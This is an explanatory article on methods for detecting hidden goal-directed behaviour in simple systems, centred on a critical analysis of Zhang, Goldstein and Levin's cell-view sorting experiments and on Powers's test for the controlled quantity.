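# Methods for detecting hidden goal-directed behaviour in simple algorithms, cellular automata and other systems

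## What it means for a simple system to have a hidden goal

Hidden goal-directed behaviour is the tendency of a system to reach or keep a state that nobody specified for it. The system can be as simple as a short program that sorts numbers, a grid of cells that all follow one rule, or a model of a few genes that switch one another on and off, but it can also be a large AI model. People mostly check that such a system does what they require of it. If a sorting program returns the numbers in order, it passes, and hardly anyone looks at what else happened along the way.

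Methods for detecting hidden goals come from cybernetics (the study of control in machines and animals), artificial life (the building of lifelike systems, mostly in software), biology and, more recently, AI safety. All of these fields face the problem that people see purpose easily, often where there is none. *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis* (Zhang, Goldstein and Levin, 2024) points out that researchers who overrate a system's capacity to pursue goals work with it inefficiently, while those who underrate it miss abilities they could have used and may also do ethical harm.

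### A goal without a mind

Most of this research uses a definition of "goal" that, unlike the usual sense of the word, does not require a mind. The definition goes back to *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), which grew out of wartime engineering. Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that Wiener and Bigelow had been trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell arrived.

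Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow describe an object only from outside, by what affects it and what it changes in its surroundings. They call its behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a "final condition", in which the object stands in a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. A torpedo that seeks its target meets this definition. A clock does not, because although somebody built it for a purpose and it runs in an orderly way, its movement tends toward no final condition.

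Unlike the clock, the torpedo has negative feedback, meaning that its distance from its target controls what it does next. Rosenblueth and colleagues hold that some signal from the goal must reach the object at some time, though not necessarily during the movement (a frog that strikes at a fly moves too fast to correct itself). They also note that feedback can go wrong, which means that a system can have a goal and fail to reach it. A machine that overcorrects will swing wider and wider around its target and miss it, much as a patient with damage to the cerebellum spills a glass of water on the way to the mouth.

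Purpose in this sense is compatible with determinism. A torpedo obeys physics at every moment, and its purpose is a fact about how it behaves, not an extra cause acting from the future. The weak point in this account is the phrase "may be interpreted", which the essay admits is vague.

Later researchers replaced the interpreter with a test. For Zhang and colleagues, a system has a goal if there is some state it can still manage to arrive at when various things get in its way. In the minimal sense, then, a goal is a state that a system tends to reach or keep despite disturbances. The system needs no awareness of the state and no inner picture of it. Nor does the definition say anything about mechanism, so it is looser than the one from 1943: Zhang and colleagues describe their sorting rules as having no feedback at all and still speak of goal-seeking. (That description is itself debatable.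 Each cell compares its value with another cell's before it moves, which is a kind of local error signal. What the rules lack is any check on whether a move succeeded.)

"Despite disturbances" covers two abilities, which Lee and McShea (2020) distinguish in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*. Persistence is the tendency to get back on course after a deflection, as when a homing torpedo turns back toward the ship after a passing pod of whales draws it aside. Plasticity is the tendency to find a course from many starting points, so it matters little whether the torpedo sets out from the south or the west. They found that the two are partly independent, and they treat both as matters of degree.

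### Complex, surprising and goal-directed

Complexity is the most common false sign of a goal. The standard examples are cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all update by the same local rule. In Conway's Game of Life, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Rules this short produce patterns that crawl across the grid. Researchers have also found moving and self-copying patterns in Lenia, a family of automata whose cells take continuous values. *Flow-Lenia* (2025) reports that researchers call these patterns "creatures".

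A system's name and intricacy don't show that it has a goal. Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University and a leading advocate of looking for goals in unlikely places, argues in *Intrinsic motivation in evolved, engineered, and hybrid systems* that a process can be complex and reliable simply by running forward, without correcting anything. He talks about goals in embryos because they can still develop normally after experimenters interfere. If experimenters cut an early embryo into pieces, the pieces develop into whole twins or triplets, not half-bodies. If they scramble a tadpole's face, with the eyes on the back of the head and the mouth off to one side, the organs move along unusual routes and still make a normal frog.

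Surprise is a worse guide than complexity to whether a system has a goal, because it depends on the observer. The results of a roulette wheel are surprising even though it doesn't tend towards any of them, and a thermostat can hold a room at twenty degrees with the window open without surprising anyone. A process with no goal can even produce the behaviour that people find most convincing as evidence of one. As Zhang and colleagues observe, a random walker will sometimes move away from a target before reaching it, which looks like patience to a hopeful observer.

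### What the rule forces and what it leaves open

Levin's case for hidden goals rests on a distinction between what an algorithm forces a system to do and what else the system does in the space the algorithm leaves open. He explains it in a 2025 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Michael Levin*. His main example comes from the sorting study, in which cells that followed the same sorting rule gathered for a while as the numbers moved into order, though nothing in the rules mentioned gathering. Levin describes such behaviour as "neither prescribed nor forbidden by the algorithm", calls it a side quest, and treats it as a minimal form of intrinsic motivation. *Short thoughts on AI alignment*, a post on his mlevin77 newsletter, goes further and claims that the real mind in a system lies in what it does "despite the design, not because of it".

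That last phrase cannot be literally true of a sorting program. A deterministic program has no freedom once its rule and starting state are fixed, because they determine every step, including any that make the cells cluster. Levin agrees in the interview that anyone could trace the clustering through the code, and his paper with Zhang and Goldstein says there is "no magic here".

A system has room for unprescribed behaviour when its specification, the statement of what it must do, leaves something open. Many programs meet the specification "end with the numbers in order", by different routes and sometimes with different results. A regularity that the specification neither requires nor forbids is unprescribed behaviour, even though the program's code fully determines it. The amount of room depends on how much the specification demands. Requiring equal values to keep their original order (a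 stable sort) leaves less open, and specifying the complete code and starting state leaves nothing open.

Levin goes much further and concludes that unprescribed patterns come from a structured, non-physical space that mathematicians already explore. The detection methods do not depend on this view, which he says is unpopular and may fail.

### An example with four cells

Take four cells in a row, with the values 1, 1, 2 and 2. Each cell also carries a label, A or B, and each value has one cell of each type. The specification is that the values end in order. It does not mention labels. Two As and two Bs can stand in a row in six ways, and sorting rules out two of them:

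| Order of labels | Possible once the values are in order? | Neighbouring pairs alike, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AABB | no | 2 |
| BBAA | no | 2 |
| ABBA | yes | 1 |
| BAAB | yes | 1 |
| ABAB | yes | 0 |
| BABA | yes | 0 |

AABB is impossible because the two 1s must fill the first two places, and one of them is an A and the other a B. Sorting therefore limits clustering to at most one pair of neighbouring cells with the same letter, but does not determine whether there will be one. If all four values were different, sorting would fully determine the final order of As and Bs. For example, cells 1A, 2B, 3B and 4A can only finish as ABBA.

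Two ordinary sorting procedures can arrange the labels differently from the same starting row, 2A 1A 2B 1B. Bubble sort passes along the row and swaps two neighbours whenever the left value is larger, until no swap remains. It finishes with 1A 1B 2A 2B, where no neighbouring labels match. Selection sort repeatedly finds the first smallest value in the unsorted part of the row and swaps it with the item at the front of that part. This gives 1A 2A 2B 1B after one swap and 1A 1B 2B 2A after the next, with two Bs side by side. Both procedures met the specification and fixed rules determined every step, but only selection sort produced a cluster.

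Selection sort has no bias toward clustering. Over the 24 possible starting rows, each procedure ends in each of the four permitted label orders exactly six times, so both average 0.5 adjacent pairs with matching labels. This is because neither procedure uses the labels. Swapping the letters on the two 1s at the start swaps them at the end and changes nothing else. A real bias toward clustering becomes possible only when the label affects how a cell moves, for example when A cells follow one sorting rule and B cells another.

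### Attractors, perturbations and null models

An attractor is a state, or a repeating cycle of states, that a system settles into. Its basin of attraction is the set of all states that lead to it. Under bubble sort, each of the four sorted rows above is an attractor with a basin of six rows, including itself.

A perturbation is a deliberate change to a system or its surroundings, made to see how the system responds. In the Game of Life, a square of four live cells on an otherwise empty grid never changes, because each of the four has three live neighbours. If an experimenter kills one of them, the square is whole again at the next step. But if the experimenter instead adds one live cell against the square's side, every cell on the grid is dead within four steps. Since the square recovers from one perturbation and not the other, a report that a pattern "repairs itself" means little unless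 the experimenter lists the perturbations tried.

Recovery of this sort also makes the minimal definition seem too broad. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* counts a woodpecker hunting for grubs as goal-directed but not a pendulum returning to rest, though both reliably head for an end state. Similarly, a ball in a bowl returns to the bottom after every push and from every starting point on the side, so it has both persistence and plasticity. The philosopher Ernest Nagel, whose view Lee and McShea summarise, excluded the ball because it has no internal parts that respond to one another to correct a deviation. Others have drawn the line elsewhere, and philosophers still disagree about whether there is an objective line.

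The ball meets the minimal definition, so we learn little from saying that a system has a goal in this sense. The more interesting question is how much of the behaviour a simpler account already explains. To find out, researchers run a null model, which is a simpler process without the suspected goal, and see how much of the behaviour appears anyway. For an animal that seems to be searching for food, the usual null model is a random walk. The choice of null model can reverse a result. Suppose a sorting procedure left an average of 0.8 like pairs in the four-cell row. The average is 1 if all six label orders are equally likely, so the procedure seems to keep like cells apart. But sorting permits only four of those orders, and their average is 0.5, so compared with them the procedure seems to bring like cells together. Only the comparison with four orders is fair, because the other attributes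 to the procedure an effect that the specification already required.

### What a claim of detection needs

Anyone who claims to have found a hidden goal has to supply three things:

- a variable that someone can measure, such as the distance to a food source or the number of like neighbours;
- evidence that the system reaches or holds some value of that variable under disturbance;
- a null model that does not do the same.

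Reaching a target value once, undisturbed, is very weak evidence that a system has a goal. Lee and McShea point out that in one or two dimensions even a random walker eventually reaches its target, as long as no boundary or repelling force prevents it. Stronger evidence comes from their measures of persistence and plasticity, which both need many trajectories. They measure persistence by how much more likely an entity is to move toward the goal than away from it after a perturbation, minus what chance alone would give. They measure plasticity by how much the path lengthens as the starting point moves farther from the goal, compared with a perfectly direct route. They set no score above which a system counts as goal-directed, and they say explicitly that the scores alone are not enough to decide this.

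For the ball in the bowl, the variable is height above the bottom, and there is abundant evidence of how the ball behaves under disturbance. But a null model with only a slope and some friction reproduces everything it does, so no grander claim is justified. The case for clustering in the four-cell row is weaker. Clustering can be counted, but nobody has disturbed the system, and choosing one of the four permitted orders at random gives the same average.

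## Sorting algorithms with broken cells and mixed rules

In the four-cell row, nothing obstructed the sort, and the labels did not affect how a cell moved. Zhang and colleagues changed both conditions by breaking some of the cells, which then obstructed the sort, and by mixing cells that followed different sorting rules. Their study appeared as a preprint in 2024 and in the journal *Adaptive Behavior* in 2025.

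Sorting was meant as a very simple model of how a body arranges itself. A tadpole's organs have to end up in the right order from head to tail, much as numbers have to be sorted from left to right. Sorting also has an advantage over living tissue, because a sorting rule is a few lines long and anyone can read all of it. When an embryo does something clever, a sceptic can always attribute it to an undiscovered mechanism.

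### Cells that sort themselves

In an ordinary sorting program, one controller sees the whole list and moves the numbers. Cell-view sorting has no controller. Each number is a "cell" that moves itself by a local rule, and all the cells act in parallel. Zhang and colleagues wrote cell-view versions of three textbook methods:

- In bubble sort, a cell swaps with its left neighbour if its own value is smaller, and with its right neighbour if its own value is larger.
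- In insertion sort, a cell swaps only with its left neighbour. It does so if its own value is smaller and everything to its left is already in order.
- In selection sort, every cell has a target place, which at first is the far left of the row. The cell swaps with whichever cell stands there if its own value is smaller. If the other cell's value is smaller, the target moves one place to the right.

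Most experiments used 100 cells in random order, with 100 runs for each condition. All three rules sorted the row. Cell-view selection sort needed about eleven times as many swaps as the traditional version, while cell-view bubble and insertion sort needed about as many as theirs. If comparisons count as steps along with swaps, traditional bubble and insertion sort took 1.5 and 2.03 times as many steps as their cell-view versions, while cell-view selection sort took 1.17 times as many as the traditional version.

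Zhang and colleagues stress that their algorithms are deterministic, and the rules contain no random choices. But each cell ran as a separate thread (a part of a program that runs alongside others), and the operating system decides the order in which threads take turns unless the program fixes it. Without a fixed order, two runs from the same starting row can make their swaps in different orders, which matters for any result that depends on which cells get ahead.

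### What a broken cell does to the sort

A frozen cell does not carry out the moves its rule specifies. Zhang and colleagues tested two kinds. A movable frozen cell never starts a swap, but other cells can swap with it. An immovable one stays in place for the whole run. The researchers did not change the rules or add a check for failed swaps.

They measured the damage by monotonicity error, which is the number of cells whose value is smaller than that of the cell to their left. These are the averages at the end of the run for two of the rules:

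| Cell-view rule | Kind of frozen cell | 1 frozen | 2 frozen | 3 frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble | movable | 0 | 0.8 | 2.64 |
| Bubble | immovable | 1.91 | 3.72 | 5.37 |
| Selection | movable | 2.24 | 4.36 | 13.24 |
| Selection | immovable | 1.0 | 1.96 | 2.91 |

All the cell-view sorts ended with fewer errors than the traditional versions. For bubble sort, the likely reason is that either cell in an out-of-order pair can start the swap, so if one is frozen, the other can still start it.

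Bubble sort is the best rule when frozen cells can be pushed aside and the worst when they can't. An immovable cell that is out of place must cause at least one error. Selection sort ends with almost exactly one error per immovable cell because its cells can jump over the obstacle, so the rest of the row gets into order around it. Bubble sort ends with nearly two because its cells swap only with their neighbours, so none can cross an immovable cell and each side sorts itself separately.

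An error count of two greatly understates this failure. Suppose the wall stands in the middle of 100 cells, with 50 on its left and 49 on its right. That gives 2,450 pairs with one cell on each side, and on average half of them stay in the wrong order permanently. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Levin describes the program as still sorting the row by moving everything else around the broken number, but when the broken cell is immovable, this is true of selection sort and not of bubble sort.

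The table's average of 2.64 errors for bubble sort with three movable frozen cells does not fit the published rule. Under that rule, two adjacent cells can stay in the wrong order only if both are frozen. One frozen cell should therefore cause no errors, as reported, but three can cause at most two. The code, the stopping condition or the error count must differ from the description.

### Delayed gratification

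Delayed gratification means temporarily moving away from a goal and ending up closer to it. Zhang and colleagues take the idea from the psychologist William James, who wrote that two magnets separated by a piece of wood press against it and never go around, while Romeo and Juliet, separated by a wall, soon find another way to meet.

To look for this in sorting, Zhang and colleagues tracked Sortedness, the percentage of cells in the right order. Whenever it fell and then rose again, they divided the rise by the fall. Every algorithm, traditional or cell-view, showed some of this even with no frozen cells. This is weak evidence, since a random walker would do the same.

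The key test was therefore whether a sort went backwards more often when frozen cells stood in its way, as it should if the backward steps were detours rather than random wandering. Bubble sort's average index rose from 0.24 with no frozen cells to 0.29 with one, 0.32 with two and 0.37 with three. Insertion sort's rose from 1.1 to 1.13, 1.15 and 1.19 over the same range. Selection sort had the highest index of the three but showed no clear trend.

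The run with no frozen cells is the natural null model. The effect in that run is already about two thirds of its highest value for bubble sort and more than nine tenths for insertion sort. The traditional versions of both sorts showed the same trend, so the trend does not depend on cells that move themselves.

The differences between the rules also don't fit the idea that backtracking is a detour. Selection sort is the only rule that gets past an immovable cell, and it did not backtrack more when there were more immovable cells. Bubble sort did backtrack more, but its cells never go around anything. They either swap places with a movable frozen cell or stop at an immovable one.

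The size of the index is also hard to interpret. Without frozen cells, the row ends fully sorted, so its gains after the falls must add up to at least as much as the falls. An average ratio of 0.24 is hard to reconcile with this, so it is safer to use the values to compare conditions than to treat them as absolute amounts.

### Another way to measure progress

Whether a sort has moved away from its goal depends on how one measures the distance. Sortedness evidently compares each cell with its neighbour, since random rows start near 50%. They would start near 1% if it compared each cell with its final place. Another standard measure counts inversions, which are pairs of cells, however far apart, with the larger value on the left.

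Take the row 3 4 1 2, with no frozen cells. Only one neighbouring pair is in the wrong order, 4 and 1, so bubble sort has only one possible first move. One way for the run to go from there is this:

| Row | Inversions | Neighbouring pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 3 4 1 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 1 4 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 3 4 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 3 2 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 2 3 4 | 0 | 0 |

Every move reduces the number of inversions, so by that measure the sort always gets closer to its goal. The first move is a step backwards that allows later gains only if we count neighbours instead. There is no obstacle to avoid, and no other move was available.

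This holds for every row. Swapping two neighbours changes only their order relative to each other. Bubble sort swaps neighbours only when they are in the wrong order, so each swap removes exactly one inversion. The same is true of insertion sort. In selection sort, a cell's target is never to its right, so every swap moves a smaller value left past a larger one and removes at least one inversion, often many. Frozen cells can prevent swaps but can't cause one that adds inversions, so by this measure none of the three cell-view sorts ever moves away from its goal.

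A sort that swaps only neighbours in the wrong order needs exactly as many swaps as the row has inversions, so the cell-view and traditional versions had to have matching swap counts. A random row of 100 different values has 2,475 inversions on average (half of its 4,950 pairs). Zhang and colleagues counted averages close to this, with 2,448.8 swaps for cell-view bubble sort, 2,482.8 for insertion sort and 2,476.02 for a mixture of the two.

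Inversions are the better measure for such a sort because they give the number of moves it still has to make. A move can lower Sortedness while bringing the sort closer to finishing, so a fall in Sortedness is not evidence of patience. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the sorts may benefit from having no step that monitors Sortedness, since such a step might have forbidden useful backward moves. They are right that it would do harm, because a program that refused every fall in Sortedness would stay stuck at 3 4 1 2 forever. But the obstacle would come from the choice of measure, since Sortedness is a poor guide to how much work is left.

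One simple explanation for why the index rises with more frozen cells is that they change which swaps happen and in what order, which can change how often the neighbour count dips. Nobody has shown that the extra dips help the row end in better order.

### Clustering by algotype

In the second half of the study, Zhang and colleagues made mixed rows by giving each cell one of the sorting rules at random. They called this rule the cell's algotype, and it stayed the same for the whole run. No rule refers to algotypes, and no cell can read its own or its neighbour's. The mixed rows still sorted completely.

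They then asked how often cells of the same algotype stood next to each other. Their two definitions of this "aggregation value" do not agree. In the methods section it is the percentage of cells whose adjacent neighbours are all of the same type, and in a figure caption it is the probability that a cell's neighbour is of the same type. With two algotypes in random order, the first would start near 0.25, because both neighbours have to match. Only the second would start near 0.5, which is the starting value they report and the one Levin gives in interviews. The caption's definition must therefore be the one behind the numbers for two rules. (For a mixture of all three rules, it should start near one third. They report 0.5 "in all cases", so their three-rule peak of 0.62 is hard to interpret.)

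When every value in the row is different, clustering has to be temporary. The values fix the final order and the algotypes were random, so the aggregation value ends near 0.5, where it began. In between, it rose:

| Mixture | Peak, different rules | Peak, same-rule control | Gap | Progress through the run at peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble and selection | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 42% |
| Bubble and insertion | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 21% |
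| Selection and insertion | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.12 | 19% |

In the control, the two algotypes were different names for the same rule. The names can't affect anything, so the average over many runs must be about 0.5 at any moment. The control's peaks are higher because the value in each run varies by chance, and the peak is the highest value the run reaches. With 99 neighbouring pairs, one standard deviation is about 0.05, so a peak of 0.6 is only two standard deviations above the average.

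The fair comparison is therefore between the two columns of peaks, and it shows a much smaller effect than a comparison with 0.5. The bubble and selection mixture peaks 0.22 above its starting value but only 0.07 above its control. The effect is still real, because the control peaks varied by only 0.04 or 0.05 from run to run, and over 100 runs even a gap of 0.04 is too large to be due to chance.

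### Fast cells and slow cells

Levin told Fridman that certain algotypes "like to hang out with their buddies". Zhang and colleagues first considered a more ordinary explanation for the clustering. Selection sort needs far fewer swaps than the other algorithms, an average of 1,095.5, so its cells might reach their places early and gather there until the slower cells catch up and separate them.

A row of six shows how this could work. Write S for a cell that follows selection sort and B for one that follows bubble sort, and start with the values in reverse:

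6B 5S 4B 3S 2B 1S

No two neighbours are alike. Suppose the S cells get ahead. The 1S swaps directly with the 6B on the far left. The 3S can't displace the 1S, so its target moves to the second place, where it swaps with the 5S. The row is now:

1S 3S 4B 5S 2B 6B

Two of the five neighbouring pairs match. Then the 2B moves left one place at a time, past the 5S, the 4B and the 3S, and the sorted row again has no matching neighbours:

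1S 2B 3S 4B 5S 6B

The cluster formed and broke up although no cell responded to another's type. One example can't show how large the effect should be, since same-rule rows also form clusters by chance. But it shows that differences in speed can produce the pattern Zhang and colleagues saw, in which clustering rises in the middle of the run and then disappears.

### Relaxing the demand to sort

If sorting breaks up the clusters, they should last longer when it constrains the cells' order less. Levin compares the constrained cells to a child kept in a maths class all day, where nobody can learn what else the child would like to do. Zhang and colleagues loosened the constraint by repeating values, because changing the rules would have made it a different algorithm. They gave the 100 cells values from 1 to 10, with ten cells of each value. All the 5s must still come after the 4s and before the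 6s, but the ten 5s can be in any order, so those with the same algotype can stay together.

This method is useful well beyond sorting. The experimenter keeps the system's rules unchanged but removes a conflict between the result the specification requires and something else the system seems to do. This side behaviour should then last if the requirement was suppressing it, but may still disappear if it was only a stage on the way to the required result.

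Aggregation lasted in the two mixtures that contained selection sort, with final values of 0.65 for bubble and selection and 0.70 for insertion and selection. This is the study's best evidence for a regularity that the rules do not prescribe. If all cells had followed the same rule, the algotype would have been only a label and the final average would have been about 0.5. Sorting also does not favour either type within a block of equal values.

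This is weaker evidence that the cells tend to cluster for its own sake. When Zhang and colleagues mixed bubble and insertion sort, which need about the same number of swaps, the clustering peaked at 0.63 when the run was 13% complete and then fell. So clustering lasted where one rule was much faster than the other and faded where they were about equal, and Zhang and colleagues accept that speed can explain this. In a block of ten 5s, the fast cells would arrive first and take the places on the left. The slow ones would fill the places to their right and stay there, because no rule swaps equal values. If every block had five fast cells followed by five slow ones, 80 of the 99 neighbouring pairs would match, or 0.81. Differences in speed could therefore account for more clustering than anyone observed.

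Levin draws a stronger conclusion in the interview, saying that the clustering gets bigger with repeated values: "It will cluster as much as you let it." The published peaks do not show this. With repeated values the clusters lasted longer, but their peaks changed little, going from 0.72 to 0.69 for bubble and selection, from 0.65 to 0.63 for bubble and insertion, and from 0.69 to 0.71 for selection and insertion.

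The results also do not support the claim by Zhang and colleagues that the clustering can "aim for" a specific value such as 0.69, since every process that stops ends at some value. To show that 0.69 is a goal in the minimal sense, they would have to disturb the clustering and see whether it returned to that value, but they disturbed only the sorting. They could start some rows with the two algotypes strictly alternating and others with all of one type on the left, and check whether both ended near 0.69.

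To test speed directly, an experimenter could also give bubble-sort cells extra turns until they kept pace with the selection-sort cells. If the clustering then disappeared, speed would be the cause. The reverse experiment would use one rule for the whole row and give half of the cells fewer turns. If those cells clustered, clustering would not require a difference in rules.

### Cells with opposite goals

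In the last experiment, the two algotypes sorted in opposite directions. One rule put the values in increasing order and the other in decreasing order, and each row started with a Sortedness of about 50%. No row became fully sorted:

| Sorts upwards | Sorts downwards | Final Sortedness |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Bubble | 42.5% |
| Bubble | Insertion | 73.73% |
| Insertion | Selection | 38.31% |

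A final value above 50% means that the upward rule had more influence. Bubble sort had more influence than either of the others, and selection sort had more than insertion sort. With bubble sort against selection sort, Sortedness dropped sharply, recovered to about 48%, and fell again, whereas with bubble sort against insertion sort it only rose. In all three pairings, the cells were more clustered by algotype at the end than at the start.

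In what Zhang and colleagues describe as a battle that ends in equilibrium, insertion sort may have lost simply because its cells rarely got to move. A bubble-sort cell can start a swap in either direction at any time. An insertion-sort cell can move only to the left, and only while everything to its left is in order, which will seldom be true when half the cells are sorting the other way. Each pairing also ran in only one arrangement, so nobody knows whether the results would be the same with the directions reversed.

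They also give two accounts of how the process ends. In the discussion, individual cells can still move while the overall pattern stays the same, but according to a figure caption, the row reaches a point after which nothing changes. The first account gives more reason to call the end state a goal, because something must be maintaining a pattern that persists while cells keep moving, whereas a row in which no cell can move is just stuck.

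### Is it still a sorting algorithm?

In March 2026 the podcaster Brett Hall, in *Reaction to Michael Levin Part 3*, accused Levin of a bait and switch. Levin had presented the results as unnoticed behaviour in algorithms that people have studied for decades. In *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, the forum user vladiim, who had heard the episode, sets out the objection. Making each number operate separately replaces the original algorithm with an agent-based system, in which many units follow local rules. People have known since the Game of Life in 1970 that such systems produce complicated patterns, so on this view it is no surprise that units with different rules separate.

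The objection is right about clustering, because an ordinary sort has one controller and one rule, and so has no algotypes that could cluster. Cell-view selection sort also differs greatly from traditional selection sort. The traditional version needs at most 99 swaps to sort 100 numbers, while the cell-view version makes more than a thousand.

The objection does not apply to the results on delayed gratification, because the traditional sorts showed the same trend when some of their cells were frozen. The problem with those results is the choice of measure. It is also not obvious that units with different rules must separate, since bubble-sort and insertion-sort cells follow different rules and separated only slightly and briefly.

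Levin had answered a related objection in the Fridman interview, a few months before Hall's episode. Fridman suggested that a computer scientist could model the clustering exactly, and Levin replied that an exact model would not diminish it. He said that a person painting a picture could be described entirely in terms of biochemistry, and the person would still have painted it. Earlier in the interview, he had made a similar point about mathematics, saying that a physicist who tracks how the air moves between two people has not captured the proof that one is explaining to the other.

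This is correct in general, since a goal in the minimal sense is compatible with determinism. But the argument supports a claim of competency only once someone has shown that the competency exists. The clustering can be real, even though the code produced it, and still be explained by speed. The speed explanation describes the behaviour at the same level as Levin's does, by referring to which cells arrive first. It also explains why the clusters last in two mixtures but not in the third, which a wish among cells to be near their own kind does not.

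### Computation for free

Levin's boldest claim is that the result may offer "free compute". If programmers wanted cells to cluster by algotype, he argues, they would have to add steps in which each cell checked which rules its neighbours were following and moved accordingly. The sorting program contains none of these steps, yet its cells cluster anyway, with no computation beyond the sorting itself. He suspects that engineers could use such by-products without expending the physical resources normally required.

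Clustering did not noticeably increase the number of swaps. The mixture of bubble and selection sort took 1,740.9 swaps on average, close to the midpoint between the two pure sorts, and the mixture of insertion and selection sort took 1,534.77, somewhat below the midpoint. The cells moved into clusters through the same swaps that sorted them, and the computer used energy for every swap.

By-products of this kind are common in computing. Counting bubble sort's swaps gives the number of inversions in the original row without any additional comparisons. Any sort also puts equal values side by side, which makes duplicates easy to find. These by-products are useful because people want the information and can read it off at the end. Clustering by algotype is less promising. When the values are different, the clustering disappears by the time the sort finishes, and at its peak it raises the share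 of matching neighbours from a half to about seven tenths. A programmer who wanted to separate the two types could do so completely in one pass through the row by reading the labels the program had assigned.

Levin also connects the clustering to a non-physical "Platonic" space of patterns. He says he will have been wrong about this space if researchers spend a few decades trying to map which physical systems produce which patterns and find only "a random grab bag of stuff". The sorting results don't help decide whether the space exists, because the explanation for them, so far as there is one, is in terms of fast and slow cells and would be the same either way.

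Attempts by others to repeat the work have been informal. *Context Completes the Rule* (2025) is a notebook that aims to replicate and extend the results, emphasising how a rule's effect depends on its surroundings. *Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, an interactive web page unconnected to Levin's group, lets visitors watch cell-view sorts with frozen cells and mixed rules. Watching a run shows clusters forming, but distinguishing a gap of 0.04 from chance takes many runs and a same-rule control, and preferably a record of the order in which the cells took their turns.

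Levin says his group has since looked at about five other systems, which he calls a small sample, and found unexpected behaviour in them too. These systems include one-dimensional cellular automata even simpler than the sorting algorithms.

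## Obstacles and disturbances as tests for a goal

Frozen cells in a sorting row are one case of a general method. To test whether a system has a goal, an experimenter interferes with it and checks whether it still reaches the same state. The interference can block a route, as a frozen cell does, or push the system directly away from the state. It can also hide information. In *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026) made parts of the grid invisible to moving patterns in Lenia.

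A procedure that combines pushing with hiding comes from William Powers, who wanted to rebuild psychology on the engineering theory of control. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, calls it the test for the controlled quantity. It has five steps:

1. Guess a variable that the system may be holding steady.
2. Disturb the variable, and work out how much it should move if nothing opposes the disturbance.
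3. Compare this with how much it really moves.
4. If it moves much less than expected, find the action that cancels the disturbance.
5. Stop the system from sensing the variable, and check that the control disappears.

### Four bars of light

In one of Powers's experiments, a person picked one of four bars of light on a screen and tried to keep it still with a control stick. The bars moved up and down, and a separate random signal disturbed each one. The stick moved all four bars equally, but it moved bars 1 and 3 in the opposite direction to bars 2 and 4.

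An observer who does not know which bar the person picked can work it out from the recordings. If the stick's movements were unrelated to a bar's random signal, the variance of the bar's position (how widely it spreads around its average) would equal the sum of the variances contributed by the stick and the signal. The chosen bar varied far less than this because the stick kept cancelling its signal. Powers estimated the odds against this happening without control at between thousands and billions to one. For the other three bars, the expected and actual variances roughly agreed in long runs.

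When Powers covered the chosen bar with a strip of cardboard, the person lost control of it. Covering the other bars had no effect.

Someone using correlations to find what the person was responding to would probably have ruled out the bar, even though it was the controlled variable. In these experiments, the stick's position typically correlated with the disturbance at more than 0.99, although the person could detect the disturbance only by watching the bar. The bar's position usually correlated with the stick's at less than 0.1, because a variable under good control hardly moves.

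The weak point of the test is the first step. In another experiment, Powers asked people to hold constant some feature of the display other than the position of one bar, such as keeping bars 1 and 4 level with each other while both wandered up and down. The stick then has to cancel the difference between the two bars' random signals, which also steadies each bar a little. If each signal had a variance of 100, bars 1 and 4 would each have a variance of 50 instead of the expected 150. An observer who tested each bar separately could mistake this for weak control of two bars and miss that the person was holding the difference between them nearly constant. Powers counted 16 features of this display that a person could hold constant, though only one at a time, and thought there might be more. A negative result therefore rules out only the variables the observer tested.

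When the guess is right, the test can also reveal the value that the system is maintaining. Suppose a rat gets one food pellet for every 10 presses of a lever and settles at 30 presses a minute, which gives it three pellets a minute. If it is controlling its rate of food, it should press 60 times a minute when each pellet requires 20 presses. If each pellet still requires 10 presses but an experimenter adds one free pellet a minute, the rat should press only 20 times a minute, and with three free pellets a minute it should stop. The rate of free food at which an animal stops pressing is therefore the rate it was maintaining. Powers reports that animals do press faster when food requires more presses, and press less when they get free food.

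### The arithmetic of feedback

Call the variable *q* and the reference value, near which the system keeps it, *r*. Let *d* be how far the disturbance would move the variable if nothing opposed it. The system pushes back in proportion to the error, *r* − *q*, and the gain *G* is the strength of this push. The variable is the sum of the push and the disturbance:

*q* = *G*(*r* − *q*) + *d*

Solving for *q* gives

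*q* = (*Gr* + *d*) / (1 + *G*)

With *r* = 0, *d* = 10 and *G* = 9, the variable moves by 10/10 = 1, because the system's push of 9 × (0 − 1) = −9 cancels nine tenths of the disturbance. Without control, *G* is 0 and the variable moves by the full 10. People in Powers's tracking experiments typically had a gain of at least 30, so at most about 3% of the disturbance remained. With a gain of −0.5, the push would add to the disturbance and the variable would move by 20.

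Powers derived an equivalent formula without assuming anything about what was inside the system. This makes the formula very general, but it also means that a system can fit it without being a controller.

A spring fits it exactly. Suppose a force of 10 newtons stretches a weak spring by 10 centimetres. With a second spring fixed beside it, nine times as stiff, the same force stretches the pair by only 1 centimetre, and the second spring supplies 9 of the 10 newtons of resistance. These are the same numbers as before, with the ratio of the two stiffnesses in place of the gain.

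The spring therefore passes the first three steps of Powers's test, and it passes the fourth because the opposing action is the measurable tension in the second spring. Only the fifth step separates it from a controller. The cardboard strip blocked the person's view but left the arm and the stick in working order. A spring's stretch can't be blocked separately in this way, because the stretch itself produces the force. Detaching the spring ends the resistance, but it also removes the mechanism that produced it.

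A system that relies on a sensor can also be fooled by a false reading. For example, a hot lamp next to a thermostat makes the heating switch off, and the room gets cold. A spring can't be fooled this way because its force depends directly on its length, not on a reading of it.

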